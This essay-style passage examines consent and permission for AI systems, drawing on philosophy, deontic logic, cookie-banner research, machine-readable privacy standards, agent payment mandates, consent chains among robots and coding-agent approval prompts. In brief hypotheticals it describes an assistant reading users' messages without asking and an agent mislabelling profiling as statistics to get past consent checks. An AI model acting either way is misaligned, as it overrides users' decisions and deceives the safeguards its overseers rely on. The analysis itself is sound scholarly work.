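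Nothing suggests that O'Brien was trying to mislead the surgeon. She testified that she held up her arm "to be vaccinated", and if that was her purpose, Manson could say that she consented, however unhappy she was about it. If she had raised her arm only to let the surgeon look for the old mark again, she would not have consented on Manson's account, but the surgeon would still have had good reason to think she had.

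The theories disagree least about mistaken clicks. Manson describes a colonel who unknowingly presses "send" on a prepared message ordering an attack. She seems to have given an order but hasn't, and the troops who obey the message are not to blame. Similarly, a record that someone pressed "Allow" is only evidence of consent, and it is weaker evidence if people often press the wrong button.

### A system that predicts willingness

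Suppose an AI assistant predicts which users are willing to let it read their private messages. It identifies 10,000 people as willing, is right about 9,900 of them, and reads all 10,000 people's messages without asking. On the performative view, nobody has permitted anything. On the mental-state view, the assistant may have wronged only the 100 who were unwilling. Keiser's theory adds that it wronged the willing users as well if a 1 per cent chance of reading someone's messages against their will was unjustified, perhaps because the assistant could easily have asked.

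Even the mental-state verdict holds only if the 9,900 have made a decision. A user who has never thought about the assistant reading her messages hasn't waived any objection, even if she would gladly allow it.

Renzo separates these possibilities with two imaginary devices. The first detects desire. It might show that someone wants to be kissed, but she could still decide not to allow it, so anyone who wants to kiss her has to wait for her decision. The second lights up only when she waives her claim against being kissed, and Renzo sees no clear reason to wait for her to say so as well.

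An assistant that predicts from past behaviour has neither device. It is more like Katya in a case Renzo takes from Mollie Gerver. Katya enters her absent neighbour's property to brace his porch before a hurricane, reasoning that people generally care about their porches. She would have drawn the same conclusion if he had refused on a whim. Renzo thinks she may well be right to save the porch, but not because the neighbour consented. He would say the same even if such inferences proved more accurate over time than responding to signs of people's actual decisions, because respecting someone's autonomy means responding to the decision she made. Prediction is easier to justify when someone can't answer, as with an unconscious patient.

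Mental-state theorists can reply that they don't permit guessing either. Alexander treats outward signs as evidence of consent, and someone who acts without good evidence can be culpable even if the other person was willing. This is a good reason to restrain a system that predicts badly, but a weaker reason to restrain one that predicts well, because that system has evidence, possibly better than a hurried yes. As its accuracy improves, it has less reason to ask, like the robot in the off-switch game.

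A mental-state theorist could still require an explicit answer as a fixed rule of evidence. Hurd warns that such rules in criminal law might convict people of completed crimes when they have wronged nobody. The drawback is much smaller for an assistant, which would sometimes ask people who had already made up their minds. The rule would also be easier to check, because an auditor can inspect a record of answers but not what users were thinking.

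Asking also leaves people time to reconsider. Harriet could change her mind about the scarf because she hadn't yet told anyone she was giving it up. If an assistant detected that a user had privately decided to get rid of her old letters and deleted them immediately, she would have no chance to change her mind.

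## Posting a letter or burning it: permission in logic

An assistant that asks before acting has to work out what the wording of the answer allows. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, seems suited to this, but an example that the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published in 1941 has been a problem for it from the start. By the usual rules, "post the letter" implies "post the letter or burn it", and a person could obey the second instruction by burning the letter.

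### From an order to a choice

Logicians usually state the problem in standard deontic logic, which grew out of work Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. O(A) means that A is obligatory, and P(A) means that A is permissible. The logic defines A as permissible when its negation is not obligatory, or P(A) = ¬O(¬A).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains both with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might go. Some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them, and there is always at least one such world. Then:

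- O(A) is true when A holds in every acceptable world.
- P(A) is true when A holds in at least one acceptable world.

Suppose posting the letter is obligatory, so that someone posts it in every acceptable world. "Someone posts it or burns it" is true wherever "someone posts it" is true, so it is also true in every acceptable world. Posting or burning the letter is therefore obligatory too.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the original order still applies and burning the letter violates it. The danger arises when someone receives only the weaker instruction. Suppose an assistant is told to post a letter and hands it to a courier with the words "post it or burn it". In this logic, that instruction follows validly from the original order, but the courier may burn the letter.

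### How one permission permits everything

A shop owner tells her assistant, "You may reply to the client or refund the order." Most people would take this to mean that the assistant may do either. In standard deontic logic, P(reply or refund) is true if the assistant does one or the other in at least one acceptable world, so it would be true even if the owner had forbidden all refunds.

The obvious remedy is to add a free choice principle: if P(A or B), then P(A) and P(B). But this has a disastrous result:

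1. P(A). The assistant may reply to the client.
2. A entails "A or B", whatever B is.
3. So P(A or B), since any acceptable world where A holds is one where "A or B" holds.
4. So P(A) and P(B), by free choice.
5. So P(B).

In standard deontic logic, permission to do A implies permission to do A or B, whatever B is. Suppose we add the rule that permission to do A or B implies permission to do each. Then permission to refund an order would also permit an AI agent to empty the owner's bank account. Anything obligatory is also permissible in this logic, so an obligation to post a letter would permit burning it. B could even be a contradiction, such as both refunding and not refunding the order. An act is permitted only if it happens in some acceptable world, and a contradiction holds in no world, so adding the rule makes the system inconsistent.

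One repair keeps standard logic, rejects line 4, and treats free choice as an inference about the speaker. The owner would have had no reason to mention refunds if she wanted to rule them out. The inference disappears if she adds "but I forget which". This suggests that it was never part of the literal meaning. But an assistant that stores only the formula P(reply or refund) has lost the record of who said this and why, which it needs to make the inference.

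Yablo points out in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility* that the same thing happens when people talk about what might be true. "Bob might be in his office or in an opium den" seems to mean both that he might be in his office and that he might be in an opium den. An explanation of free choice that worked only for permission would therefore be incomplete.

Other logicians change the meaning of "or" or "may" so that line 4 holds and line 3 fails. Line 3 is open to doubt anyway. In an example from Shi (2024), *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems*, a child may eat an apple, but it hardly follows that the child may eat an apple or drink alcohol.

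But giving up line 3 is not enough. Replying to the client is logically equivalent to "replying and forwarding her file to a competitor, or replying and not forwarding it". If equivalent descriptions permit the same things, free choice makes permission to reply imply permission to reply and forward the file. To prevent this, the new semantics must let two descriptions of the same acts differ in what they permit.

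A third repair leaves P alone and adds another operator. Let d mean that all normative demands are met. The two kinds of permission, as Shi sets them out, are:

> P(A) = ◇(d ∧ A): it is possible to do A and meet every demand.
>
> Pˢ(A) = □(A → d): necessarily, if A happens, every demand is met.

Free choice holds for Pˢ, because if "A or B" guarantees that all demands are met, so does each of A and B. Line 3 fails, because A's being safe doesn't make B safe. But Pˢ(reply) also implies Pˢ(reply and forward the file). The owner could truly say "you may reply" in this sense only if there were no wrong way to reply, which is the case for very few permissions.

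### Acts that nobody thought of

Many logicians call Pˢ "strong permission", but von Wright's distinction between weak and strong permission is different. In his sense, an act is weakly permitted if nothing forbids it, and strongly permitted if a norm or person expressly allows it. The P of standard deontic logic is weak, since it requires only that there be no obligation to refrain from the act.

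The difference between weak and strong permission matters most for acts that nobody foresaw. Suppose a parcel comes back undelivered, and the assistant thinks of asking the client's employer for her new address. The shop owner has never considered this. If weak permission is enough, the assistant may ask, but if it needs strong permission, it has to wait until someone allows it.

An owner who relies on weak permission therefore has to think of every harmful act in advance, while one who relies on strong permission has to think of every useful one. Forgetting a useful act usually causes only a delay, as long as the assistant can ask, but forgetting a harmful one may let the assistant do something that nobody can undo.

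The consent rule for AI systems uses both standards. An act that crosses someone's boundary needs strong permission from that person, but for everything else the rule requires only weak permission. So whether the assistant may ring the employer depends on whether the client gets to decide who learns that she has moved, and someone has to settle that before the logic is useful.

### A small rule book

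*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre, 2007) starts from the observation that people can obey or break a norm such as "post the letter", but the norm is neither true nor false. The paper therefore represents a conditional norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that x should happen in situation a.

To find out what a set of norms requires, one takes the facts and everything that follows from them, collects the x of every norm whose a is among them, and adds whatever follows from those results. Three rules describe this simplest version:

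- **Strengthening the input:** from (a, x), derive (b, x) whenever b entails a.
- **Conjoining outputs:** from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x and y).
- **Weakening the output:** from (a, x), derive (a, y) whenever x entails y.

Weakening the output is the step that Ross objected to, so it survives here. But a permissive norm now has a place of its own, as in this rule book for the shop:

| Norm | Pair | Kind |
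|---|---|---|
| Answer every complaint | (complaint, reply) | Obligation |
| Give no refund after 30 days | (late, no refund) | Obligation |
| Faulty goods may be refunded | (faulty, refund) | Permission |

Makinson and van der Torre call x negatively permitted in situation a if the obligations don't yield (a, not x). This is weak permission. If the goods are faulty, a refund is negatively permitted, but so is deleting the client's account, since no rule mentions it. Negative permission can also disappear as the assistant learns more. Once it learns that the client is complaining after 40 days, the ban on late refunds applies.

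Positive permission depends on the permissive norms and can be static or dynamic. The static permissions are what follows from the obligations when a single permissive norm is added to them as if it were another obligation. For example, if an assistant must reply when a client complains about faulty goods, and may give her a refund, then it may do both. Permission to delete her account does not follow. Adding a norm that allowed a replacement would not permit the assistant to give her both a refund and a replacement, because only one permissive norm is used at a time.

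Dynamic permission limits what the owner can forbid later. She can't ban refunds on faulty goods sent abroad without contradicting her earlier permission, because strengthening the input extends that permission to those goods.

The rule book still fails when the goods are faulty and the complaint is late. Strengthening the input brings in both "refund" and "no refund". Conjoining them gives a contradiction, which entails everything, so the assistant may again do anything.

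Later work deals with such conflicts in different ways. *Permissive and regulative norms in deontic logic* (Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, 2023) mentions accounts that treat permission as an exception within a ranked set of norms, and accounts that treat it as derogation, or cutting back an existing prohibition. If the owner ranks the permission above the ban, the client gets her refund. The owner has to supply the ranking because nothing in the three norms shows which should win.

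### A day off

Even without a conflict, the assistant has to know what a permission covers. The philosopher David Lewis studied this in *A problem about permission* (1979), using a game in which a master gives a slave orders and permissions. At any time, the sphere of permissibility is the set of possible worlds in which the slave does as he should. It starts out containing every world.

Commands are easy to describe. If S is the current sphere and [A] is the set of worlds where A happens, a command to do A leaves the worlds that belong to both:

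> new sphere after a command = S ∩ [A]

The natural counterpart for permission would add every world where A happens:

> new sphere after a permission = S ∪ [A]

Lewis shows why the union rule is wrong. A master has ordered his slave to carry rocks every day of the week and to keep away from the master's wine. On Thursday he permits the slave to do no work on Friday. Under the union rule, every world where the slave rests on Friday becomes permissible, including worlds where he also stays away on Saturday or spends Friday drinking in the wine cellar. The master actually permits only some ways of taking Friday off. He hasn't said which, but, as Lewis writes, "somehow, that is understood".

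Lewis looks for a principle that determines which worlds a permission should add to those already permissible. Adding as few worlds as possible is too strict, because it would add just one, and even a slave who had to spend his holiday in prayer could choose when to take a breath. Adding the worlds most similar to those already permissible would, on a natural measure of similarity, permit him only a holiday spent lifting weights at the gymnasium, because that is the holiday most like carrying rocks.

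Another idea is that a new permission makes permissible the worlds that were least impermissible before. Lewis objects that working out degrees of impermissibility is at least as hard as the original problem. Yablo adds a counterexample in which the master forbids eating animals and then allows lobster. Nibbling at a lobster had been less forbidden than eating a whole one, so on this principle the new permission would cover only nibbling.

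The slave might instead consider what the master wants. Lewis replies that if the slave knows the master's purposes, he doesn't need commands, and if he doesn't know them, they can't guide him. This seems to overlook partial knowledge, since a slave may know that his master is fond of the wine without knowing enough to run the estate. Yablo objects more convincingly that a permission should fully cancel the orders it replaces. If the master wanted the rocks at the top of the hill, the holidays that best serve his purposes are those on which the rocks still get there, so the slave would hardly get the day off.

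Permission raises the problem of scope. A patient who permits an operation has permitted only some ways of doing it, and an owner who allows a refund has not necessarily allowed her assistant to pay it into a different account or add a voucher. A more detailed instruction, such as "Refund this order in full, to the original card", excludes many unwanted refunds, but the assistant still has to judge which of the many remaining possible worlds the owner meant. The consent rule requires an act to fall within the scope of someone's consent, and Lewis's examples suggest that no simple formula will calculate that scope from the words of the permission and the earlier prohibitions.

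Treating permissions as deletions from a list of orders doesn't solve the problem either. The master gave one order covering the whole week, and Lewis notes that a permission may partly undo several orders without fully undoing any. The slave could split the order into seven daily ones and delete Friday's, but then the result depends on how he splits it.

Makinson and van der Torre face a similar difficulty with a cottage that should have neither a fence nor a dog, though if it has a dog, it must have a fence and a warning sign. To find what applies when there is a dog, they keep the largest sets of norms whose results are consistent with that fact. If the ban on fences and dogs is a single norm, it is removed, and the cottage needs a fence and a sign. If it is two norms, the ban on fences can be kept without the ban on dogs, so one of the sets forbids the fence. They leave open whether this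 dependence on wording is a strength or a flaw.

### Being allowed and being able to allow

In Lewis's game, only the master can change the sphere of permissibility. If he tells the slave that there is no work tomorrow, he grants a holiday. If the slave repeats the sentence to an onlooker, he only reports a holiday, and the report is false if the master never granted one. Likewise, an AI assistant that reads "you may refund this order" in a message has to know whether the writer was granting permission, reporting it or making it up.

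The ability to grant permission is a power in Hohfeld's sense, and having that power is different from being allowed to use it. Suppose a shop clerk has authority to approve refunds, but his manager has told him not to approve any above £100. If he approves one for £150, he breaks his instructions, but the customer may still be entitled to the money. A customer's flatmate is in the opposite position. No rule forbids her to tell the shop to charge the customer's card, but saying so doesn't give the shop permission.

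Nesting one P inside another doesn't capture this, since P(P(A)) means only that it is permissible for A to be permissible. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave a formal account of what they called institutionalised power. It uses a "counts as" relation, in which one person's act counts as bringing about a certain result within a given institution. The clerk's signature counts as approving a refund even if he shouldn't have signed, but the flatmate's doesn't. A system that relies on consent needs similar rules about whose "yes" counts, and for what.

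### Acting with someone's consent

None of the formulas so far includes who acts. STIT logics, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", add the agent. At each moment several futures are possible, and each agent's choice rules some of them out. The formula [A]x means that x holds in every future compatible with A's present choice, so A has made sure of x whatever anyone else does.

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) combines this operator with another for what an agent ought to see to, and gives procedures that let a computer work out what follows. Choices in that logic are instantaneous, whereas consent has to come before the act it permits. Other versions, such as the one in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025), add time.

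For acting with consent, it helps to read [A]x as "A sees to it that x holds at the next moment". Let c mean that B has consented to A's bringing about x. "A sees to it that x, with B's consent" then takes two steps:

1. At one moment, [B]c. B sees to it that the consent exists.
2. At the next moment, c ∧ [A]x. The consent exists, and A sees to it that x.

If A ticked the consent box on B's behalf, the record might look the same at step 2, but step 1 would be false. To turn this into a rule, one can borrow a device from Shi, who translates permissions into STIT by using a proposition d_A to mark A's permitted acts. Where x crosses B's boundary, the rule is:

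> □((d_A ∧ [A]x) → c)

In every future open at that moment, if A's act is permitted and ensures x, then B has consented to x. This condition covers only what A ensures, but many harms also depend on what other people do.

Shi imagines two factories on a river, where more than 100 grams of a pollutant a day will kill the fish. The smaller factory can release up to 60 grams. The city tells the larger one that it may release any amount as long as the fish don't die. The permission could cover any amount up to 100 grams, in which case the fish might survive, or only up to 40 grams, in which case they will survive whatever the smaller factory does.

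Someone who lets a shop share her order history "as long as nobody can identify me" leaves the same ambiguity. She may be permitting the shop to share anything that could stay anonymous, or only what nobody could trace to her, whatever other data they hold. Shi's logic has a separate operator for each reading, and two more for the weaker claims that some permitted act ensures a result and that some permitted act leaves it possible. Shi proves that none of the four can be defined from the others. A program can check whether a formula holds in a model in time proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the size of the model.

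But Shi's models take the set of permitted acts as given and don't record who permitted them. A logic of consent would also have to specify when B's choice gives A permission. On the simplest reading, [B]c is true even if c was going to happen whatever B chose. A stricter operator, deliberative STIT, requires that c was not already settled, so that B's choice made a difference. That excludes consent that B could not withhold, but not the consent of a shopkeeper who signs at gunpoint, since he could have refused and been shot.

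## Cookie banners and privacy choices that machines can read

European law already applies something like the consent rule to the boundary of a person's phone or computer. Under the ePrivacy Directive, a website needs a user's consent before it stores or reads anything on her device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service she has asked for. An online shop can remember what is in her basket without asking, but it has to ask before it places a cookie (a small file that identifies her browser) to help advertisers follow her from site to site. Most sites ask for this consent with a cookie banner.

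The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, sets the standard for a user's consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the user must give it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the organisation relying on it must be able to show that the user consented. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) draws further requirements from regulators' guidance. A site has to name every organisation that will process the data, let the user decide on each purpose separately, and wait for an answer before setting cookies. Regulators and companies still dispute whether a site may turn away people who refuse or, as Meta has done, charge them. The GDPR also allows some uses of personal data without consent, such as using a customer's address to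 deliver an order.

In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a lottery website run by the company Planet49. The entry form had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to track entrants' browsing for advertising unless they unticked it. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because nobody could tell whether an entrant had agreed or had never noticed the box. An entrant who saw the box and decided to allow the tracking had consented on the mental-state view, but not under the ruling, because she had done nothing to show her decision.

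### Clicking without reading

Few people have time to become as informed as lawmakers assume. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American internet user visited about 1,462 different sites a year and that a typical site's policy took about 10 minutes to read. Reading each policy once would take about 244 hours a year.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to join NameDrop, a social network the researchers had invented. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and the others spent an average of 73 seconds on it, though it should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service said that NameDrop could share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would pay with their first-born child. Nearly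 all the students agreed to the terms, and 98 per cent missed these clauses. No court would enforce the clause about the child, so it could do little harm. The clause about employers is more worrying because a real company might write something like it and rely on it.

Cookie banners often make refusing harder than agreeing. In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK, all using one of five popular consent services. They set three minimum conditions: users had to take a clear action to agree, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 80 sites, or 11.8 per cent, met all three. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and about a third treated behaviour such as scrolling or simply visiting the page as consent. The researchers didn't assess the wording or the colour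 of the buttons, so the share of banners that fully complied with the law was probably lower.

Among sites that listed their outside companies, the typical one named 315. On sites that also described these companies, the descriptions averaged almost 8,000 words per site, or about 32 minutes of reading.

Nouwens and colleagues then tested how the design of consent notices affects people's answers. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent notices to the sites they normally visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Showing the notice as a banner instead of blocking the page made no difference to the rate, though people ignored banners more often.

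The sample was small and consisted mostly of students, so the exact figures may not apply to other people. But *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the regulation, describes larger experiments, with over 80,000 users, in which the position of a notice, the number of choices and pre-ticked boxes also influenced decisions. Nouwens and colleagues report that ticking the options in advance raised acceptance in those experiments from 0.16 per cent to 83.55 per cent. The review also describes an inspection of consent notices on 300 news sites, 297 of which used dark patterns, meaning designs that steer or trick people into a choice.

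None of these designs changed what a company would do with the data of someone who agreed. If a user who would have refused agrees because a button is missing, her agreement is poor evidence of what she had decided about her data.

### Harms that no single choice reveals

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that better banners would not be enough. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), he points out that even a careful, well-informed person deals with too many organisations to manage her privacy with each. She also can't judge the harm of giving away one piece of data, because the harm depends on what others later combine it with.

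For example, a woman might let a pharmacy record her purchases, a map service record her journeys and a calendar service store her appointments. Each decision could be sensible, but a company that obtained all three records might work out that she was pregnant before she had told anyone. None of the banners covered that inference, and the other two records might not have existed when she answered the first banner.

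This is a problem for a rule that checks one act at a time, because each company can have valid consent for what it collects even though the woman never agreed to anyone drawing the conclusion. The rule could treat the inference as a separate crossing that needs its own consent, much as Demski's robot has to avoid working out things its owner never meant to share. But then a system would have to recognise a sensitive inference before making it, and asking "May we work out whether you are pregnant?" would already reveal the suspicion.

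One reply to Solove is that bad design is to blame. People have rarely had a fair chance to manage their own privacy, since most of the banners that Nouwens and colleagues examined failed the minimum conditions. If the reject button were as prominent as the accept button, more people would refuse, and companies would have less data to combine. This seems right, and it gives regulators a good reason to enforce the law. But better design would not fully solve the problem, because the woman in the example could have read three honest banners and still accepted all of them.

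Better design also can't make people interested in hundreds of companies. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, only 17 of 1,280 answers selected particular purposes or companies. The researchers suggested that users could delegate these choices, for example to a knowledgeable friend or a browser program, rather than concluding that sites should remove detailed controls.

### The browser that believed every policy

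The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an early attempt to make privacy choices readable by machines. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, adopted it in 2002. A site described its data practices in a standard format, the user set her preferences once, and her browser compared the two. If she didn't want sites to share her data with advertisers, the browser could warn her or block a site's cookies without making her read the policy.

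A full P3P policy was long, so sites could also send a compact policy with each cookie, a string of short codes for practices such as sharing data or keeping it indefinitely. Microsoft's Internet Explorer used these codes to decide whether to block cookies from outside companies. But it could not check whether the codes were true, and it ignored any that it didn't recognise. Google sent a sentence stating that it was not a P3P policy, and Internet Explorer let the cookies through because the sentence contained none of the codes that would have made it block them.

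In *Token Attempt* (2010), Pedro Leon, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in about a third of them. Thousands of sites used identical invalid policies, which people had recommended online as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking cookies.

Nouwens and colleagues write that P3P never spread widely because ordinary site owners found it too complicated and no government pressed browser makers to use it. The W3C retired the standard in 2018. P3P automatically compared a user's wishes with a site's promises, but it did nothing to make the site keep those promises.

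### Writing the conditions down

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard since 2018, can express more detailed terms. Suppose Maya lets a research group combine her running records with other people's until the end of 2027, as long as it anonymises them first and doesn't pass them on. Without the web identifiers that a complete file needs, the policy looks like this:

```
{
  "type": "Agreement",
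  "assigner": "Maya",
  "assignee": "ResearchGroup",
  "target": "MayasRunningRecords",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "aggregate",
    "constraint": [{
      "leftOperand": "dateTime",
      "operator": "lt",
      "rightOperand": "2028-01-01"
    }],
    "duty": [{ "action": "anonymize" }]
  }],
  "prohibition": [{ "action": "distribute" }]
}
```

The permission allows the group to aggregate the records, and the constraint limits this to dates before 1 January 2028 ("lt" means "less than"). The duty is something the group must do to use the permission. The prohibition forbids the group from distributing the records.

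ODRL also handles conflicts like the one in the shop's rule book, where one norm allowed a refund and another forbade it. A policy's writer can specify that permissions override prohibitions, or the reverse. If she specifies neither, a conflict voids the whole policy. But the format can't determine how much the group has to remove from Maya's records to make them anonymous, especially if someone could recognise her from the routes she runs.

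Such a policy also needs a system to enforce it. Ordinary access control checks whether a person may open a file, but doesn't check again after she opens it. Under the usage control model that Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu published in 2004, a system can check a user's rights, her obligations and the surrounding conditions both before and during use, and can stop the use if they no longer hold. If the group's analysis is still running at midnight on 31 December 2027, the system shuts it down. Using the data can also change what is permitted, for example when each analysis counts towards a limit of ten.

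This lets Maya's conditions apply after someone has accessed her data, which she needs to set an end date or withdraw consent. But the software can enforce those conditions only on data it controls. If a researcher photographs the screen, the software cannot enforce them on the photograph.

### One answer for every website

Simpler signals express a single choice. More than 15 years ago, some browsers began offering "Do Not Track", a setting that sent every site a signal that the user didn't want to be tracked. The advertising industry ignored it, according to the German news report *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*.

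Global Privacy Control, which dates from 2020, works in much the same way but has legal force in some places. The browser sends each site a signal that the user doesn't want it to sell her data or share it with third parties she doesn't know. Kollnig (2026) writes in *Digital Omnibus Proposal Could Finally End Europe’s Cookie Banner Problem* that twelve US states now require businesses to honour the signal and that hundreds of thousands of websites have adopted it. A California law will require every browser to offer such a signal by January 2027.

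Kollnig, who has worked on this technology and favours it, adds that online advertising hasn't collapsed as a result. That is some evidence against the worst predictions, though the signal covers only selling and sharing data, and most people may never switch it on.

Global Privacy Control signals a refusal, which is easier to automate than consent. A user can refuse all sales of her data without knowing who the buyers are, but consent that general would hardly be specific or informed enough for the GDPR. In Europe, sites already need consent for tracking cookies, so a refusal signal would mainly save people from refusing repeatedly.

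The European Commission proposed such a system on 19 November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Mondaq's *EU Proposes Sweeping Reforms To The GDPR, Cookie Rules, Data Act*, the proposal would have required websites and apps to let people consent through automated, machine-readable mechanisms, and browser makers to let users grant or refuse consent. Users would have managed their choices site by site, and a site would have had to wait at least six months before asking again. The relevant provision, Article 88b, exempted news media that depend on advertising.

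The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) urged governments to keep Article 88b because it would give people one consistent way to express their choices. Germany and France opposed it, warning of damage to the European economy, and Google told governments that advertising revenue would collapse. The European Publishers Council's *Press Publishers Slam EU Digital Omnibus Council Deal* (2026) objects that central settings would give browser makers more control over publishers' relationships with their readers. This concern is fair because a few companies make most browsers, and whoever designs the setting can steer people's answers.

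The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, left Article 88b out of the negotiating position it announced on 21 October 2026 in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the Council dropped the entire browser proposal. The Council would instead allow more cookies without consent, such as those that measure a site's audience. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that sites would also have to wait four months after a user's answer before asking again, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. The two bodies must then negotiate, so Article 88b could still return, but as of November 2026 no such duty is law.

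Both approaches would reduce the number of banners. The Commission's would have let software send the user's answer, while the Council's gives her a choice in fewer cases.

### Agents that carry a signature

An AI agent that shops or books travel needs to show others what its user has authorised. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which does this with mandates, digitally signed records of the user's instructions. If the user is present for the purchase, she signs a cart mandate for particular goods at a particular price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate, a standing authorisation for any purchase that meets conditions she sets in advance, such as "running shoes in my size, under £90, before Friday".

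A valid signature lets a shop or bank check that the mandate came from the user's key and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that she understood it. An intent mandate also has the problem that Lewis found in permissions, since she probably didn't mean to allow shoes that she can't return, even if they cost £89. Google has released a specification and sample code for AP2. The sample code can show that the software works, but not how well people's mandates express what they want.

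Agents also have to deal with other people's conditions. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) considers what happens when one agent accepts the terms of another agent's service. Kadaboina, an independent researcher, once built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each human user had accepted. The typical user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records showed that people had accepted the terms, but not whether they understood or followed them. Kadaboina argues that agents could do better because they can check each clause every time they act.

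Anumati, named after the Sanskrit word for consent, uses three kinds of record:

- **The policy document** lists the service's terms clause by clause, as permissions, prohibitions and obligations. It uses ODRL's vocabulary where possible.
- **The consent record** states, for every clause, whether the agent understood it and whether it disputes it. The service must block any function governed by a clause that the agent disputes or didn't understand.
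- **The adherence event** records, before each action, which clause the agent considered, what it decided and why.

New terms call for new consent. A change in the agent's model, tools or instructions can also call for it, because the changed agent may interpret the same clause differently.

Kadaboina tested parts of this with a program that checked every state the consent process could reach within small limits, such as three versions of the terms. The program found no state in which an agent used the service without a consent record. Kadaboina also wrote 35 software tests and ran a demonstration with two agents. In the demonstration, a marketing agent accepted terms that prohibited combining customers' data to profile their behaviour. The system then blocked the agent's request labelled as behavioural profiling and allowed its request labelled as statistical analysis.

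The demonstration shows that the system can stop an agent that labels its requests honestly. An agent that labelled profiling as statistics might well have got through, because the scheme relies on agents to report their purposes and reasoning honestly. P3P's compact policies had the same weakness. The records prove only that the agent wrote down a reason before acting, though Kadaboina calls them "proof of adherence". Kadaboina acknowledges that a malicious agent could create false evidence, but argues that a recorded promise would at least make its bad faith easier to prove later.

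### A patient, three robots and a dose of medicine

When agents pass tasks to one another, the last one may know very little about what the person agreed to. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes that robots carry a record of consent with six parts:

> C = ⟨H, A, S, T, E, P⟩

For a hospital patient who accepts help from a robot, the record might contain the following:

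| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Person consenting | The patient |
| A | Acts allowed | Helping her wash and dress |
| S | Place | Her room and bathroom |
| T | Time | 8 a.m. to noon today |
| E | Exclusions | No lifting |
| P | Whether the robot may delegate | 0, meaning no |

The delegation flag P is 0 unless someone sets it to 1. This matches the Hohfeldian point that permission given to one person doesn't extend to another.

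In Haklidir's main example, a patient agrees that a robot nurse may help with her daily care. The nurse asks a pharmacy robot to deliver her medication, and the pharmacy robot asks a bedside robot to give it to her. Three hours after the patient agreed, the bedside robot is about to give her a drug without access to the original conversation or her preferences. Each handover may have seemed reasonable, but her consent to "daily care" is now being treated as consent to medical treatment.

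Haklidir suggests a score for deciding when a robot should ask again. It combines how irreversible the act is, how long ago the person consented, how many handovers there have been and how vague the original words were, each on a scale from 0 to 1. In the example, irreversibility counts for 0.4 of the total and the other three for 0.2 each:

| Factor | Score | Weight | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
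| Irreversibility of giving the drug | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Three hours' delay, out of a maximum of eight | 0.375 | 0.2 | 0.075 |
| Handovers | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Vagueness of "daily care" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

The total of 0.495 is above the example's threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask the patient. Moving her pillow would score 0.215, so the robot could do it without asking. The threshold also has to be high enough to avoid needless questions, because people who face too many requests start approving them without thought.

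The score measures how risky it is to rely on old or vague consent, not whether the consent covers the act. If the bedside robot arrived immediately, the delay term would fall to zero and the total to 0.42. On the score alone, the robot could then give the drug, even though what the patient agreed to would be the same. Another part of Haklidir's design detects that medication is missing from the list of allowed acts. Under the consent rule, that would be enough to stop the robot, whatever the score. But Haklidir requires a new request regardless of the score only for acts that can't be undone, such as a surgical cut.

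Nobody has tested this design on robots. Haklidir chose the numbers to illustrate the method and describes the formulas as scaffolding for a system that has yet to be built. The framework also assumes that the patient gave her first consent freely, and it cannot yet handle revocation. If she tells the robot nurse that she has changed her mind while the bedside robot is bringing the medicine, the design has no way to pass her refusal down the chain in time.

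## Approval prompts in coding agents

Programmers already answer permission requests from AI agents every working day, whereas nobody has tried Haklidir's robots on a patient. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on its user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. She can approve that one act or set a rule such as "don't ask again for this kind of command", which is a standing authorisation because it covers future acts without a new request for each. Approving every act takes constant attention, while setting a rule requires her to foresee what the agent might do under it.

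### A yes for every act

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts a task, so they do object when a question is about what they want done.

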